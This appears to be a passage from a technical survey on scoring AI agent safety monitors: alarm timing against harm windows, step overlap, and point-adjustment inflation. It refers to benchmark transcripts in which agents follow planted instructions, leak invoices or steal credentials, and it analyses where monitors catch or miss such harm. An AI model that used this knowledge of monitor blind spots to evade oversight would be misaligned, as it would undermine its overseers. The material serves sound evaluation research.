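In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, on which they tested 17 monitor configurations. The median harm window is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 messages for planted instructions.

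On decomposition attacks, the seven monitors in the main results separate unsafe from safe transcripts well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 for the highest score in each transcript. Their recall under the cap is 0.78 to 0.96, but their window credit is only 0.14 to 0.50.

These figures use the best threshold for each metric, so a monitor's recall and window credit may come from different thresholds. The next table uses one threshold per monitor, set beforehand on separate safe transcripts. It covers five ways of prompting Gemma 4 on 1,059 decomposition transcripts. For comparison, the last column gives the window credit at the best threshold.

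| What the monitor does | Early, % | Timed, % | Late, % | No alarm, % | Timed at best threshold, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes suspicious passages, then scores the quotes | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 49.5 |
| Estimates the probability that the latest action is malicious | 58.7 | 34.2 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 34.2 |
| Rates the agent's current message on its own | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 33.4 |
| Rates the current action, given the conversation | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 43.3 |
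| Rates the intent behind the whole conversation | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 16.6 |

Almost all the lost credit comes from early alarms, and late alarms never exceed 2%. The monitors would therefore rank quite differently if scored by how often they stop the agent in time to prevent the harm, which is the sum of the early and timed shares. The intent monitor, which ranks last on window credit, would stop 93% of the attacks, and the monitor that rates single messages would stop 77%.

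Some of the early alarms miss the window by a single message. The intent monitor scores every message, including the user's, and often raises its alarm on a user's request just before the agent acts on it, but the window cannot open until the agent replies. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the intent monitor's scores on agent messages, its credit at the best threshold rose from 0.17 to 0.41, close to the 0.43 of the monitor that rates actions in context. Most of the difference between the two monitors came from which messages they could flag.

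Pramod and colleagues also tried a grace period, which opens the window a few messages before E. A four-message grace period raised the five monitors' credit by 0.14 to 0.27 at their best thresholds and left their order unchanged. With 16 messages, the order changed, and each monitor's credit came within 0.07 to 0.20 of its recall. The choice of threshold affects the ranking more than a short grace period does. The monitor that rates actions in context ranks second of the five at its best threshold but fourth at the threshold fixed beforehand.

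Planted instructions give very different results. The monitor that rates actions in context has a window credit of 0.95 on them, and the one that scores quotes has 0.90, even though the window is only about two messages wide. This is probably partly because the agent does nothing suspicious until it reads the planted text, so there is little to trigger an early alarm. The benchmark also makes the onset conspicuous, because it includes a transcript only if the agent names the attacker's target or says it is following the planted instruction in its first harmful turn. Agents that comply without announcing it may be harder to catch in time.

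The intent monitor fails here for another reason. The safe transcripts in this part of the benchmark also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores. The monitor gave its maximum score to so many of these transcripts that no threshold could bring its false alarm rate below 63%.

### Correct forecasts and lucky false alarms

An early alarm can mean that the monitor detected signs of the coming harm, or that it raised a false alarm in a transcript that happened to turn harmful later. Window credit counts both cases as failures, while plain recall counts both as successes.

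The false-alarm rate gives a rough estimate of how many early alarms are due to luck. A monitor that could not distinguish a safe transcript from the part of an unsafe one before E would raise early alarms no more often than it raises alarms on safe transcripts of the same length. The five monitors in the table raised alarms on 8% to 13% of safe transcripts but raised early alarms on 44% to 89% of unsafe ones, so luck can explain only a small part of their early alarms.

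Pramod and colleagues also inspected 21 alarms that came more than one message before E, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for someone's credentials, which the labelling rules place before the onset. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labels there were probably late. One had nothing harmful before it. Because the sample is small, the true share of such baseless alarms could be as high as about 24%, but the result supports the view that most early alarms are forecasts.

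An alarm raised before the first harmful step can still be wrong. For 548 of the harmful transcripts, Pramod and colleagues made a copy in which the agent refuses at that step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions raised an alarm on 28% to 48% of these copies, always before the refusal. Each copy is identical to its original up to the refusal, so an early alarm that prevents harm in the original would also stop an agent that was about to refuse.

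How bad an early alarm is depends on the deployment. If a user is working toward a harmful goal step by step, the operator may want to end the conversation even if the agent would have refused. The argument for penalising early alarms is stronger when the preparatory steps are ambiguous and many ordinary users take them too.

### The chance of hitting a wide window

The cap on false alarms limits the credit a monitor can earn by guessing. If its alarms were unrelated to the content, and safe and unsafe transcripts were equally long, it would raise an alarm on at most 10% of the unsafe transcripts, so its window credit could not exceed 0.10.

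The cap doesn't rule out a monitor that detects unsafe transcripts but can't locate the harm within them. If such a monitor raised its alarm at a random step of the mailbox transcript, the alarm would fall inside the five-step window 42% of the time.

In the decomposition attacks, the first commitment comes an average of 9.4 messages before the goal onset, and the execution usually comes one message after the onset, so the average window has about 11 messages. The transcripts average about 36 messages, so a randomly placed alarm would land in the window roughly 30% of the time.

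For the monitor that scores quotes, 41% of first alarms fell inside the harm window. The figure was 43% for the monitor that rates single messages and 37% for the one that estimates probabilities. These rates are only modestly better than random placement. The rates for the other two monitors were 22% and 4%, well below chance, because their alarms are consistently early.

A grace period also makes the window easier to hit by chance. Four extra messages would raise the random hit rate from about 30% to about 40%, so a monitor that raises alarms at random would also get up to 0.1 of the gain of 0.14 to 0.27. A window credit of 0.95 for planted instructions is much stronger evidence of accurate timing than 0.50 for decomposition attacks, because the window for planted instructions is two messages long and a random alarm would rarely hit it.

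### A fixed number of steps after divergence

Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, use a window of fixed width. Their transcripts come from coding agents, and each unsafe one has a label on the step where the agent diverges from its task by committing a violation. If s_r is that step and s_d is the first alarm, the early intervention rate is

EIR_k = (runs with s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + k) / (unsafe runs with an alarm),

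where k is 3 by default. An alarm before the divergence counts as premature and earns no credit. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, instead credited every alarm at or before the violation, so its figures are not comparable with those of the latest version.

The "early" window can include alarms raised after the harm has occurred. If the divergence in the mailbox transcript is step 8, the window covers steps 8 to 11, so an alarm at step 11 would earn full credit even though the invoices left the company three steps earlier. If the divergence is step 4, the window covers steps 4 to 7, and only monitor B gets credit.

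The main test used 108 unsafe and 108 safe transcripts. A monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini had an EIR of 0.89, while StaticGuard, which searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns, had 0.23. An alarm at a random step would have scored 0.24. StaticGuard raised an alarm on 86% of unsafe transcripts, but also on 78% of safe ones. Its alarms on unsafe transcripts came an average of five steps before the divergence. Unlike the early alarms on the misuse benchmark, these were probably mostly false alarms that happened to fall in unsafe transcripts.

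Like the mean distance from the onset, the EIR leaves out unsafe transcripts without an alarm, which can make a monitor that rarely raises an alarm look better than it is. Felicia and colleagues ran the same monitor on three models.

| Model | EIR | Recall | False alarms on safe runs | Unsafe runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.95 | 5.6% | 92 of 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 5.6% | 93 of 108 |
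| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.9% | about 92 of 108 |

All three caught practically the same number of unsafe runs in time. The EIR of o4-mini is higher because it raised no alarm on runs where GPT-4.1-mini raised a badly timed one. Its low rate of false alarms on safe runs is still a good reason to prefer o4-mini, but the model doesn't prevent more harm. Felicia and colleagues also give the product of EIR and recall, which has all unsafe runs as its denominator and is the closer equivalent of window credit.

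The EIR also depends on the window width k. On a separate development set, where scores were lower overall, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's EIR rose from 0.34 at k = 1 to 0.91 at k = 10, and StaticGuard's rose from 0.11 to 0.58. The GPT-4.1-mini monitor scores higher at every width, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of three to 1.6. The transcripts have at most 20 steps, so the 11-step window at k = 10 covers more than half of even the longest.

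Felicia and colleagues also report the mean signed distance from the divergence, which they call the intervention gap. For the GPT-4.1-mini monitor, the median gap is 0 and the mean is −0.4. The mean is negative because 7% of alarms were premature, typically by four steps.

### Interception and premature intervention

Zhang and colleagues use separate rates for catching a violation and for acting too soon. Their benchmark, MobileVeto, has 210 unsafe runs of phone agents, each paired with a benign run that performs the same operations with the user's permission. The interception rate is the share of violating actions that the guardrail blocks as unsafe. The premature-intervention rate is the share of violations for which the guardrail blocks a step before the intervention window opens, when the evidence does not yet justify a block.

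| Guardrail | Interception, % | Premature intervention, % | Benign runs blocked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 76.2 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| The same model, only prompted | 64.5 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, only prompted | 95.5 | 13.4 | 7.6 |

On interception alone, training improved the small model by 12 percentage points. But the prompted model's first two rates add up to 123%, so for at least 23% of violations it blocked too early and then also blocked the violation itself. This is possible only because the recorded run continues after a block.

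If the first block had ended the run, the interceptions that followed a premature block would not have happened. The prompted model could then have intercepted at most 41.4% of violations, the share without a premature block. MobileGrail would have intercepted at least 71.0%, even if it had later caught every violation on which it blocked prematurely. Its advantage under a first-alarm rule is therefore at least 29.6 points.

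A block inside the window but before the violation counts towards neither rate. If a guardrail blocks the choice of a wrong recipient but then allows the transfer in the recording, Zhang and colleagues count a miss, although the first block might have prevented the transfer in live use. That block would count as a success under window credit.

A first-alarm rule doesn't fit every deployment. In a live test on 110 phone tasks, MobileGrail told the agent why it had blocked an action and then let the agent continue. The agent completed 58 tasks with the guardrail and 48 without it, while fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. When an agent can recover from a block, a premature block is a smaller error than window credit implies, and the guardrail's later decisions matter too.

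### What the first alarm leaves out

This metric uses only the first alarm and leaves out the other risk scores. At a threshold of 5, monitor B's first alarm is at step 3, where the planted text arrives, so B earns no credit. B gave its highest score, 7, to steps 4 to 9, which would help a reviewer reading the finished transcript, but the metric does not count those scores. At a threshold of 7, it also leaves out the 6 that monitor A gave to the first commitment, which a slightly lower threshold would have caught.

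An alarm also earns the same window credit wherever it falls inside the window. In the password transcript, an alarm at message 25, before the deceptive emails go out, earns the same credit as one at message 67, just before the final theft. The problem is worst in wide windows, where an attack can do a lot of damage before it reaches its main goal.

*StepSafe* uses a graded alternative in its training rewards. Before the first visible sign of risk, continuing scores +1 and stopping scores −1. From that sign until the violation, asking for clarification scores +1, stopping scores +0.5 and continuing scores −1. At the last preventable step, stopping scores +1 and the other two choices score −1.

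Suppose both monitors could block a step before it runs, and an evaluator added up these scores on the mailbox transcript. The first sign is at step 4, and the violation and the last preventable step are both at step 8. Monitor B would get 3 points for continuing through steps 1 to 3 and 0.5 for stopping at step 4, for a total of 3.5. Monitor A would get the same 3 points, lose 4 by continuing through steps 4 to 7, and gain 1 by stopping at step 8, for a total of 0. The graded score is higher for B because its alarm came earlier, but the weights are a matter of judgement, and in a long window the penalties for continuing would dominate the total.

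A simpler remedy is to report the early, timed and late shares at several thresholds, along with how far into the window the timed alarms fall. This needs no extra runs if the evaluator keeps every score. Pramod and colleagues let each monitor score the whole transcript, even after an alarm, so anyone with the stored scores can later apply a different threshold or window.

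## Overlap between flagged steps and the harmful span

An auditor who reads a finished transcript may need to find every harmful step, for example to undo the damage. The label is then a span of steps, and the evaluator compares the flagged steps with that span.

A span suits harm that continues or builds up, such as the leak in the mailbox transcript or the stalker's series of innocent questions. A single destructive command is better labelled as a point. Spans also reduce the effect of small disagreements between annotators. If one annotator starts the mailbox span at step 4 and another at step 5, their labels still share five of six steps.

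### Step-wise scores and intersection over union

Let S be the set of steps in the harmful span, F the set of flagged steps, and |X| the number of steps in a set X. Then

precision = |F ∩ S| / |F|,

recall = |F ∩ S| / |S|,

F1 = 2|F ∩ S| / (|F| + |S|),

intersection over union (IoU) = |F ∩ S| / |F ∪ S|.

IoU is the number of steps that are both flagged and harmful, divided by the number that are flagged, harmful, or both. The table gives the IoU between the mailbox span, steps 4 to 9, and several sets of flags, including both monitors' flags at threshold 7.

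| Flagged steps | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 (monitor A) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 to 9 (monitor B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| All 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Flagging every step scores higher than monitor A on both F1 and IoU, although A's two flags are correct and include the step that sends the invoices out. If a share h of the steps is harmful, flagging every step gives an IoU of h and an F1 of 2h/(1 + h). These baselines are high when the harmful span covers most of the transcript, so they should be reported beside the monitor's score.

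On a single transcript, F1 and IoU always rank predictions the same way, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Their averages over several transcripts can rank monitors differently. A monitor with an IoU of 0.50 on each of two transcripts has a lower average IoU than one with 1.00 and 0.05 (0.50 versus 0.525), but a higher average F1 (0.67 versus 0.55). This happens because F1 exceeds IoU most when overlap is moderate.

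Safe transcripts have no harmful span, so they need a separate rule. Their IoU is 0 if any step is flagged and undefined (0/0) if none is. Scoring the undefined case as 1 would mix detection with localisation, as MobileRisk's score does, so it is clearer to average IoU over unsafe transcripts only.

### Dependence on the threshold

All these scores depend on the alarm threshold, and monitor B's perfect result owes something to a threshold that happens to suit it.

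| Threshold | F1, monitor A | F1, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

A is ahead at thresholds of 8, 4 and 3. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, point out that a score computed after thresholding depends on both the detector and the threshold. Some evaluators use each detector's best threshold, here 4 for A and 6 or 7 for B. But finding the best threshold requires the labels, so the result is an upper limit on what the monitor would achieve in use. Choosing the threshold on separate transcripts avoids this.

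### Good coverage with a missed start

Step-wise scores don't depend on where in the span the flags fall. In the mailbox transcript, flagging steps 5 to 9 and flagging steps 4 to 8 both give an IoU of 0.83, although only the second set includes the onset at step 4. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with two predictions that overlap an anomaly equally. Many metrics score them the same, even though one is prompt and continuous and the other starts late and switches on and off.

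The problem grows with the length of the span, because the same delay lowers IoU less on a longer span. If a monitor misses the first d steps of an L-step span and flags the rest, its IoU is 1 − d/L. Starting four steps late lowers IoU by 0.67 on a six-step span but by only 0.10 on a 40-step one.

In the password transcript, suppose the span runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending the deceptive emails, to message 68, where it mails out the stolen data. A monitor that flags messages 41 to 68 has an IoU of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78, but the agent sent the deceptive emails at message 32, nine messages before the first flag. A good overlap score is therefore weak evidence of onset accuracy, which needs its own metric.

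### Hits above a minimum overlap

Some metrics count a span as found only if the flags cover at least a set fraction of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, write this version of recall as

(1/n) Σ 1[overlap_i / L_i ≥ θ],

where n is the number of spans, overlap_i is the number of flagged steps in span i, L_i is its length and θ is the required fraction. With θ = 0.5, monitor A misses the mailbox span because it covers only a third of it.

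Sørbø and Ruocco explain that a minimum overlap is useful because an operator may miss a long, subtle anomaly if the alert within it is short. The opposite view is that one alert is enough because the operator will investigate the surrounding data. The second view is more convincing for the mailbox transcript, since a reviewer who opens step 8 sees the invoices going to an outsider. In the stalker's transcript, however, a short flag might fall on a question about bus lines, where the reviewer would see no sign of the harm.

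Requiring a minimum fraction of the span to be flagged makes the score easy to explain, but it ignores differences in coverage between results on the same side of the cutoff. It also needs a matching condition on precision, because flagging every step covers every span. Sørbø and Ruocco test a stricter metric with both conditions: the flags must cover at least 10% of a span, and at least half of each flagged stretch must be anomalous. Monitor A would pass with these settings, but so would a monitor that flags all 12 steps, because exactly half of them are harmful.

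### Range-based precision and recall

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, designed a recall that evaluators can adapt to their purpose. It combines four considerations: whether the monitor flagged any part of the span, how much it flagged, which part, and in how many pieces. For one span, it is

recall = αE + (1 − α) × γ × (Σ δ(i) over flagged steps) / (Σ δ(i) over all steps in the span).

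E is 1 if the monitor flagged at least one step of the span and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight of this existence reward. The weight of the i-th step of the span is δ(i). Every step has weight 1 under a flat weighting, while the weights fall from L to 1 under a front-end bias and rise from 1 to L under a back-end bias. The factor γ is 1 if a single unbroken run of flags overlaps the span, and typically 1/x if x separate runs do. Overall recall is the average over spans.

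Precision measures the share of each run of flags that lies in a harmful span, applies the same kind of penalty if the run touches several spans, and averages the results over runs. It has no existence reward.

The table gives recall on the mailbox span with α = 0 and γ = 1/x.

| Flagged steps | Flat | Front-end bias | Back-end bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 (A at threshold 7) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
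| 4, 7, 8 and 9 (A at threshold 5) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 to 9 (B at threshold 7) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising α to 0.5 would increase A's flat recall at threshold 7 from 0.33 to 0.67, and raising α to 1 would increase it to 1. Recall for the same two flags can therefore range from 0.14 to 1 depending on the settings, so it cannot be interpreted without them.

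The choice of bias should depend on what happens after a step is flagged. Tatbul and colleagues recommend a front-end bias when an early response is critical and a back-end bias when the response is irreversible, because it is then better to wait for certainty. In an artificial test, they compared predictions at the front of each anomaly with mirror-image predictions at the back. With a front-end bias, the F1 score was 0.42 for the front predictions and 0.11 for the back predictions. With a back-end bias, the two scores were reversed.

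A front-end bias only partly solves the problem of missed starts. In the password transcript, it lowers the late monitor's recall from 0.64 to 0.41, which still looks like partial success.

The fragmentation penalty is harder to justify. When A's threshold falls from 7 to 5, the monitor finds two more harmful steps, including the first commitment, and raises no false alarm. Its flat recall stays at 0.33 because the flags now form two runs and the penalty halves the score. Yang and colleagues object that a penalty of 1/x can unfairly lower the score of legitimate detections that are slightly broken up. Wagner and colleagues defend penalising extra alarms because an operator can't know that two alarms belong to the same event and has to investigate both. That reasoning suits an operator who is paged for every alarm, but extra alarms add little work for an auditor who sees all the flags on one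 screen.

Averaging precision over runs can also inflate the score of a monitor that flags mostly harmless steps. Suppose a 60-step transcript has a harmful span from step 21 to step 29, and a monitor flags steps 22, 24, 26 and 28, plus every step outside the span. Four of its six runs of flagged steps fall entirely within the span, so its range-based precision is 0.67, although only 4 of its 55 flagged steps are harmful.

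*Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022) used this trick on four datasets, flagging alternate points within one easily recognised anomaly and everything outside it. The range-based F1 was 0.85 to 0.99, while no real detector exceeded 0.46. The step-wise F1 of the same predictions was only 0.10 to 0.42. A monitor is unlikely to do this on purpose, but its range-based F1 could be somewhat inflated if its scores repeatedly cross the threshold during obvious harm.

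### Affiliation scores

Overlap measures give no credit for flagging a step just outside the harmful span. Huet and colleagues introduced affiliation scores as an alternative. These scores measure the distance between the flagged steps and the span, and compare it with the distance a random guess would achieve.

Affiliation precision is the average, over all flagged steps, of the probability that a random step would lie at least as far from the harmful span as the flagged step does. Affiliation recall is the average, over all harmful steps, of the probability that a random step would lie at least as far from the harmful step as the nearest flag does. When a timeline contains several harmful spans, the method divides it at the midpoints between them, scores each zone separately and averages the results. Zones without flags do not count towards precision.

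Monitor A's flags lie inside the span, so its affiliation precision is 1. Recall takes one calculation per harmful step:

| Harmful step | Distance to A's nearest flag | Steps at least that far away |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 11 of 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 of 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 of 12 |

The average is 0.78, which gives an F1 of 0.88. Huet and colleagues treat time as continuous, but the rounded figures are the same here.

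Affiliation scores need a different baseline from step-wise scores. Flagging every step gives an affiliation recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2 + p²/2, where p is the share of the zone that is harmful. When harm is rare, the resulting F1 is about 0.67, so a monitor with that score can be no better than one that flags every step. On the mailbox transcript, flagging every step gives an affiliation F1 of 0.77. Monitor A scores higher than flagging every step on affiliation F1 but lower on step-wise F1.

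Recall can be much higher when the metric tolerates near misses. On a series of Twitter mentions of Apple's stock symbol, a detector called Greenhouse had a step-wise recall of 0.06 but an affiliation recall, which gives credit for near misses, of 0.98. It made few predictions, but they overlapped the anomalies or came close to them. The affiliation recall is a fair measure if the goal is only to direct a person to the right area, but it would be misleading if someone had to undo each harmful step.

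Affiliation scores also ignore direction. A flag at step 3 of the mailbox transcript, just before the span, gets the same precision as one at step 10, just after it. Because distance is measured relative to the size of the zone, a larger miss in a wide zone can lower the score less than a smaller miss in a narrow zone. In an example by Sørbø and Ruocco, a prediction with a total distance of 14 steps had a slightly higher affiliation F1 than one with a total distance of 2.

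Wagner and colleagues checked 37 metrics against nine formal properties, such as preferring earlier alarms and fewer false ones. No metric satisfied all nine. Step-wise F1 satisfied three, range-based F1 satisfied one, and affiliation F1 satisfied none. This is weaker evidence against affiliation scores than it seems, because the properties rest on the assumption that the labels are correct. Tolerance for near misses is most useful when labels are wrong, and annotators of transcripts often disagree.

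Satisfying all nine properties doesn't guarantee a sensible score either. Wagner and colleagues propose a metric, LARM, that satisfies all nine, but its penalty for one false alarm is larger than its reward for perfect detection. A monitor that finds every span and raises one false alarm therefore scores below one that never raises an alarm. A second version, ALARM, lets each detected anomaly offset two false alarms by default.

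### Long spans and separate spans

Pooling steps over a whole benchmark gives long spans most of the weight. Suppose one transcript has a harmful span of 40 steps and nine others have spans of three steps each. A monitor that covers only the long span has a pooled recall of 40/67 = 0.60, and one that covers only the nine short spans has 0.40. If recall is computed for each span and then averaged, the first monitor has 0.10 and the second has 0.90.

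As with AUROC, equal weights are usually easier to defend, but averaging over spans makes the score depend on how annotators divide the harm. If an agent leaks files in three messages and the annotator marks three spans instead of one, that leak gets three times the weight. Averaging within each transcript and then across transcripts prevents this. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a compromise that weights each span by the square root of its length, which would give the two monitors 0.29 and 0.71.

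### Harmless steps inside a span

Tatbul and colleagues define an anomalous range as one with no normal points inside it. Harmful spans in transcripts rarely fit this definition exactly. An agent that is stealing data may pause to answer an unrelated question. In the mailbox span, steps 5 to 7 (searching for invoices, opening them and attaching them to a draft) leak nothing, so an annotator could mark only steps 4, 8 and 9 as harmful.

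| Treatment of steps 5 to 7 | F1, monitor A | F1, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Left out of the count | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The ranking of the monitors reverses depending on whether the annotator counts three preparatory steps as part of the harmful span. When the status of such steps is unclear, the most defensible option is to leave them out of the scoring, so that flagging them doesn't affect a monitor's score. But an unrelated step in the middle of an attack should count as harmless, because flagging it is a mistake.

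### Counting steps or tokens

Steps can differ greatly in length, so recall can depend on whether it is measured by steps or by tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Suppose step 6 of the mailbox transcript, which includes the text of the invoices, has 3,000 tokens, and every other step in the span has 200. Monitor A's recall is 0.33 by steps but only 0.10 by tokens. A monitor that flagged only step 6 would have a recall of 0.17 by steps and 0.75 by tokens, but most of the flagged tokens would be invoice text that the agent didn't write.

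Measuring overlap in steps suits a monitor that judges actions, because each action is one decision however much output it produces. Measuring it in tokens is better for a monitor that highlights passages, or for estimating how much a reviewer must read. Excluding tool output from the token count keeps a large file from dominating it. Affiliation scores can use steps, tokens or clock time, because they work on unevenly spaced data.

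### Span labels in agent benchmarks

Of the agent benchmarks described so far, OpenClawBench comes closest to span scoring. Liu and colleagues recommend IoU when span labels are available, and their annotation process records where each anomalous segment starts and ends, but the public data include only the onset and the steps cited as evidence, not the spans. The detectors they tested classify whole transcripts, so there are no span scores to compare with a new monitor's.

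People have not checked those spans either. In an audit of 140 transcripts, 103 were anomalous according to both the released labels and the human consensus. The released onset was within one step of the consensus onset in 97 of those 103, but the audit did not check where the anomaly ended. The evidence steps are an imperfect substitute for a span because a step can be evidence of an anomaly without being harmful itself, such as an error message that the agent later ignores.

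*SCOPE*, MP-Bench and HINTBench label separate steps rather than spans. HINTBench matches flagged steps one-to-one with harmful steps up to three positions away, which would be too lenient for a continuous span. For example, the mailbox span covers steps 4 to 9. A monitor that flagged steps 7 to 12 would get a perfect location score under this rule, because each flag can be matched with the harmful step three positions earlier. Its step-wise F1 would be 0.50, because it flagged three harmless steps and missed the first three harmful ones.

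## Point-adjusted scoring and the inflation it caused

An even more lenient rule counts a whole harmful span as found if the monitor flags any step in it. The rule comes from time-series anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in a stream of measurements such as a website's traffic. Researchers there call it point adjustment because they call each measurement a point, the equivalent of a step in a transcript. For years they scored most detectors this way, although random numbers could score higher than published methods.

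### Where the rule came from

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a detector for a large internet company's business figures, such as page views and orders, recorded every minute. They argued that the people who watch such figures are satisfied with an alert anywhere in an anomalous stretch, "if the delay is not too long", and don't care about single points. Other metrics already reflected this preference, but few researchers used them, probably because they were complicated.

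Xu and colleagues therefore counted every point in an anomalous stretch as flagged if the detector flagged any point in it. They left points outside these stretches unchanged, then computed precision, recall and F1 as usual.

In one example, ten points contain two anomalies, at points 3 to 5 and 8 to 10, and the detector flags points 1, 4, 5 and 6. Without adjustment, precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and recall is 2/6 = 0.33. The adjustment counts point 3 as flagged too, which raises precision to 0.60 and recall to 0.50. The second anomaly still counts as missed.

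The rule did little harm in this setting. Anomalies made up only 0.4% to 1.5% of the points, and Sørbø and Ruocco note that the anomalies were much shorter than those in some datasets where others later applied the rule. Xu and colleagues also reported the average delay before the first alert, which the adjusted F1 does not measure.

The rule then spread without these safeguards. Sørbø and Ruocco cite 16 papers that used adjusted F1 and 14 that used ordinary F1. Some papers reported only the adjusted score. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) still describes the adjustment as the usual practice. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports both adjusted and ordinary F1.

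### Random scores against published detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared seven published detectors with random scores that ignored the data. They used five common datasets: SWaT and WADI from small-scale water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from server machines.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best published, adjusted F1 | Random, ordinary F1 | Best published, ordinary F1 |
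|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four datasets and four of the seven detectors on SMD. Without it, random scores get about the same F1 as flagging every point, as expected from a detector with no information.

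On MSL, the seven detectors had an ordinary F1 of 0.190 to 0.217, at or barely above the random score of 0.190, but their adjusted scores ranged from 0.678 to 0.927. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores would conclude that the detectors worked and that some were much better than others.

Adjusted scores are also weak evidence of which detector is better. Across the methods with both scores, the correlation between adjusted and ordinary F1 was −0.59 on SWaT and 0.41 on WADI, though each figure is based on only a few methods.

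Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, found the same problem independently. On one of their seven datasets, a random detector had an adjusted F1 of 0.96.

Kim and colleagues also compared the seven published detectors with two baselines: an untrained neural network and a score equal to the size of the input signal. Without the adjustment, only one detector, GDN, had a higher F1 than both baselines on more than one dataset. Adjusted scores had risen for years, which made it hard to notice that progress was small.

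### How the inflation arises

Suppose a detector flags each point at random with probability p. It misses an anomalous stretch of L points only if it flags none of them, so it hits the stretch with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If a detector flags each point at random with probability p = 0.02, and a series of 1,000 points contains one anomaly of 100 points, the probability that the detector flags at least one point in the anomaly is 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87. It typically flags 2 of the 100 anomalous points and 18 of the 900 normal ones.

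| | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed points | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 18 | 98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted | 100 | 18 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The adjustment counts 98 missed points as correct flags and leaves the false alarms unchanged. Sørbø and Ruocco identify the resulting precision of 85% as the real flaw. A recall of 1 is reasonable if one alert is enough to find the anomaly. But 18 of the 20 original flags were wrong, so an operator who checked them all would find only one in ten justified.

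The random detector gets an even higher F1 if the evaluator uses the labels to choose the best threshold, as Kim and colleagues did for every method. That threshold is usually the highest score inside the anomaly. A normal point has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring above all 100 anomalous points, so about nine false alarms remain, and F1 is about 0.96.

With an anomaly of five points among 1,000, the same threshold would produce about 166 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.06. The rule can therefore be nearly harmless on short, rare anomalies but fail badly on long ones. In most of the five datasets, the average anomaly lasts hundreds or thousands of points. In SMD it lasts about 90, and anomalies make up only 4% of the data, which explains why random scores did worst there.

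Gim and Min (2023), *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function*, is the better source for the formula, because the version Kim and colleagues printed divides the probability of a miss by the share of anomalous points. In the example above, that would give a recall of −0.33.

### Requiring more than one flag

Kim and colleagues proposed the best-known fix, PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged more than K% of its points. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and K = 100 gives the ordinary F1. In the example, the detector flags 2% of the anomaly, so at K = 20 its F1 stays at the unadjusted 0.03.

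Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the F1 over all values of K from 0 to 100 to avoid choosing one. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) uses the same average and chooses the alarm threshold on separate validation data.

However, a random detector can pass the coverage test by flagging more points. If it flags a quarter of the 1,000 points, it will usually cover more than 20% of the anomaly. It then gets credit for all 100 anomalous points and has 225 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.47. Flagging every point would give an F1 of 0.18.

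Gim and Min's measurements are consistent with this. At K = 20, random scores reached 0.475 on MSL, matching the best of three published detectors, and 0.496 on SMAP, where the best detector reached 0.410. On both datasets, one of the three, AnomalyTrans, had the highest score under ordinary point adjustment but fell below random scores at K = 20.

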